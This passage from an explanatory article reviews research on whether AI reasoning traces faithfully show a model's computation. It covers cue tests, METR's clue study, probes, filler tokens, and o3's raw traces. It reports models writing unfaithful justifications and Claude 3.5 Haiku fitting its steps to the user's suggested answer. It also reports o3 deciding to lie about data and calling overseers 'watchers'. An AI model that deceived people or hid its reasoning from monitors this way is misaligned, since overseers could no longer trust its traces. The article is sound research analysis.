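The gap between the graders is widest for the professor cue. The key-phrase method counted 97% of those traces as faithful and Claude only 54%. Most of the traces probably mentioned the professor, but Claude often did not count the reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. With Claude as grader, faithfulness rates ranged from 36%, for a cue telling the model that it had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation, to 79%, for a cue that presented the answer as stolen from an answer key.

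Young ran each question only once without a cue. When a model is nearly split between options, any rewording can change its answer, so some "influenced" answers may have moved to the cued option by chance. In those cases, omitting the cue would not make the trace less faithful.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when the prompt contains no planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unfaithful reasoning on 16.3% of the pairs, ChatGPT-4o on 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 on 5.3%.

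### Cues that take work to use

A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing any reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) therefore objects that a cue's absence from the trace reveals little about the steps that the model does need to write. If a model can take in a cue in a single pass through the network, there is little reason to expect the trace to mention it.

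To test this, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote 131 clues that ranged from trivial to complicated. One clue gives the expected answer to a mathematics problem as the number of characters in "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet consectetur adipiscing elit" plus 4,002. A model has to count the 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056. METR paired the clues with problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue.

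They also measured how likely each model was to find a clue's answer without writing anything, and counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if the probability was 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, they found only three traces that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may be labelling errors.

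METR's standard for these counts is looser than the one in the earlier hint tests. For example, given the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, get 16, add 7 and answer 23. METR's looser standard counts this trace as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though the story about the dream is false. The strict standard requires the model to admit that it used a clue, and the models did not do this reliably even when the clues were complex.

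Part of the result follows from the design, because a model that cannot solve a clue without writing has to write something helpful or it will fail and drop out of the sample. The helpful text could still have been unreadable, but the study found almost no sign of that. The study also used an unusual prompt that pushed models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR was concerned that this prompt might make models mention the clues more often than usual.

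The two sets of results are consistent if a trace records calculations more reliably than motives. For a mathematics problem, readers usually want to know about the calculation.

### Following one calculation inside the network

In hint tests, researchers infer a model's computation from its answers. Anthropic's researchers looked for the computation directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent something recognisable, and traced how these features affect one another.

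One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active for 36 + 59, but also when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model used the feature to predict the year, which the feature's activity alone would not have shown.

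With the same method, they compared two written calculations. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It computed the square root of 64, as written in the trace, and still got 8 when the user suggested a different final answer. In the second, the model had to find 5 × cos(23423), but it cannot compute that cosine internally. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

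The model internally derived 0.8 from the user's answer of 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, since 4/5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for either number made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model wrote steps that led to the new one. The cosine is about 0.76 (in radians), so this trace was invalid as well as unfaithful.

The same model can therefore write a faithful trace for one problem and an unfaithful one for another. These are selected cases in which the method worked, and the method captures only part of what the network does. It did not show why the model used the user's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a reasoning model, and nobody has published an equally detailed account of a calculation in o1 or o3.

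### Answers settled before the trace ends

Longer traces need a cheaper method. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from the network's internal activity. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each trace, they compared three ways of predicting the final choice:

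- The probe reads the internal activity up to that point.
- The model itself has to answer at once.
- Another language model reads the text so far and reports whether it indicates an answer.

On MMLU, where most questions test knowledge, the probe and the immediate answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated a choice. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted option B with more than 90% confidence before R1 wrote anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such writing performative.

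The harder questions in GPQA Diamond gave a different result. The predictions started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader grew along the trace, with 0 meaning that they grew at the same rate:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is sharp for R1, but GPT-OSS-120B's gap on the harder questions was still about half its gap on MMLU. Difficulty also depends on the model. Among R1 versions of different sizes, the largest version's answers were the most predictable at the start of its traces, while the smallest version's answers became predictable only in the second half.

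"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this reasoning. Even if a model would choose B if it had to answer now, checking B may still be useful, and sometimes the check changes the answer. In a question about Python, the probe predicted the option that was right for an older version of the language, with confidence reaching 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

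Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking are relevant to the dispute over whether an "aha" means anything. Boppana and colleagues write that these turns occur almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence shifts, but their counts for R1 on MMLU support a weaker claim. The turns made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. The researchers also checked whether turns and shifts in confidence occurred within ten steps of each other, and the results differed between models and question sets. Phrases of doubt are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty in a response, but a reader cannot rely on any single one.

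### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the network, but not that the network uses it or how the network obtained it. The probe may also have learned something correlated with the information, such as the problem's difficulty.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps. They trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be right from the model's internal state just before it answered. The probe's average AUC was 0.81, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding information about the last step raised the average AUC to 0.83, with 0.87 in the best layer. Probes that used only the first steps reached about 0.63.

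This is good evidence that the network's state late in a solution is related to success. It is weak evidence about faithfulness, because by then the text often already contains a wrong value, and the probe may be responding to that visible error. The labels also cover only final answers, so the probe was not trained to distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Sun and colleagues also pushed the model's internal state towards the path typical of correct solutions. Accuracy rose modestly, so at least some of what they measured affects the answer.

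### Tokens without content

Researchers can use filler tokens to test whether extra text helps regardless of its meaning. The small transformers in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) needed special training to benefit from filler, and commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it on common benchmarks.

Newer models do answer more accurately with filler text. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when a string of numbers such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. On questions where a model needs one fact to look up another, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of filler, according to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop*.

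Two studies from July 2026 give more detail. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested open models on facts and short equations, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models on arithmetic. The first five rows below come from the first study and the others from the second.

| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
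|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Recall a name and give one letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Short chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Five to seven nested operations | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 57% |
| Five to seven nested operations | Kimi K2.5 | 23% | 23% |
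| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | GLM-5 | 42% | 39% |

Filler helps most reliably when a model has to recall and combine facts or follow a short chain of equations. About half of the models gained more than 3 points on multiplication, but none of the seven open models gained more than 1.5 points on nested arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on nested arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert the filler themselves for this model and warn that the selection of attempts may have affected its result.

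The kind of filler also affects accuracy. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 91% to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning.

#### Values behind the dots

Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the network computes while it processes the dots. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to its intermediate states and shows which token each state is closest to producing. On questions such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), one number typically appeared at the early dots, the other at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

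To test whether the model used these values, they copied the internal states at the dots from one question to another. In questions that added a number to one recalled fact, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. The model therefore used information held at the dots, though it clearly had other sources too. Such information does not explain every gain, because in one of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests, filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from receiving any information about the question.

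The result most relevant to written reasoning comes from the equation problems. A typical one states that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer at once, these values formed one after another in successive layers at the position of the answer. When dots came before the answer, the sequence was spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the network right before the model wrote it.

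In this task, the written numbers matched the computation in both content and order. This is direct evidence that the steps were faithful, although it comes from 500 short, fixed-format problems and a model without reasoning training. The filler dots, by contrast, seem to give a model more room for the calculation it would have done anyway, which fits the theoretical result that filler cannot support a long chain of dependent steps.

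### The trace as stored working state

Levy and colleagues treat the text a model has written so far as stored state, because the model has only that text to work from when it writes the next token. On this view, the text can help the model with its next computation without describing the computation that has already taken place.

The Catalan numbers illustrate the difference. A program that has stored 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can get the next term by multiplying pairs of earlier terms:

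1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

It can also use a shortcut that multiplies the last term by 18/6:

14 × 18/6 = 42

Both methods store the same list of correct numbers, and the first method needs them all, but a reader cannot tell from the list which method the program used. A trace can likewise contain the right intermediate results but omit how the model got from one to the next, as with 36 + 59.

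Levy and colleagues extend their idea of a private encoding from numbers to words, so that "I need to reconsider this approach" could encode something unrelated to reconsidering. This is possible, but the measurements so far give it limited support. In the equation problems, a written 81 corresponded to 81 in the network, and the models METR tested wrote out hard clues in readable form. Levy and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. Some clearly are not, but others accurately record the results of a calculation and leave out the rest of it. The state view accounts for both kinds but does not predict which one a given model will write.

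### The raw traces of o1 and o3

Among well-known models, o3 is the obvious candidate for having used a private vocabulary. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published excerpts from its raw traces. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions" from a trace in which o3 decided to lie about scientific data. The Decoder reports that "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in the traces than in ordinary web text. Some of the odd words had fairly stable meanings, such as "watchers" for human overseers, but others, including "illusions", changed meaning between passages.

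In the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo says this vocabulary grew sharply during capabilities training, and even faster on benchmarks such as GPQA than on alignment tests. The words never settled into fixed meanings, so they are probably not a simple code in which each odd word stands for one ordinary word. They could still serve a purpose in context, or they could be habits that training never removed because they did no harm.

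A trace with odd wording can still be readable overall. The mathematicians who read 29 raw traces of o3-mini-high could follow them well enough to judge how the model had found its answers. The wording of traces has not changed in the same direction across all later models. According to OpenAI's system card for Codex 5.3, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens are in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

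In the system card for o1, OpenAI warned that people might not be able to fully read the model's reasoning traces or rely on their faithfulness, either then or in the future. Traces can be hard to interpret even with full access. OpenAI has since described an experimental model whose reasoning about its own tests became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training.

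Outsiders have seen much less of the reasoning. When Apollo tested o1, it could not see the raw trace and had to ask the model for a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that it was unclear whether such summaries were faithful. Young's results give a reason to doubt that visible text can substitute for the trace. By a rough keyword count, when the planted cue had changed the answer of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the model mentioned the cue in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers.

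Outsiders can plant a cue in a question to o1 or o3 and see whether the answer changes, but without the raw text they cannot check whether the trace mentions the cue. They also cannot edit a step and let the model continue, or delete "marinade" and "vantage" to see whether accuracy drops. Probes and transplants also require the model's internal states, which OpenAI has not released for either model. Once developer access to o3 ends, outsiders will no longer be able to run new tests on its answers either.
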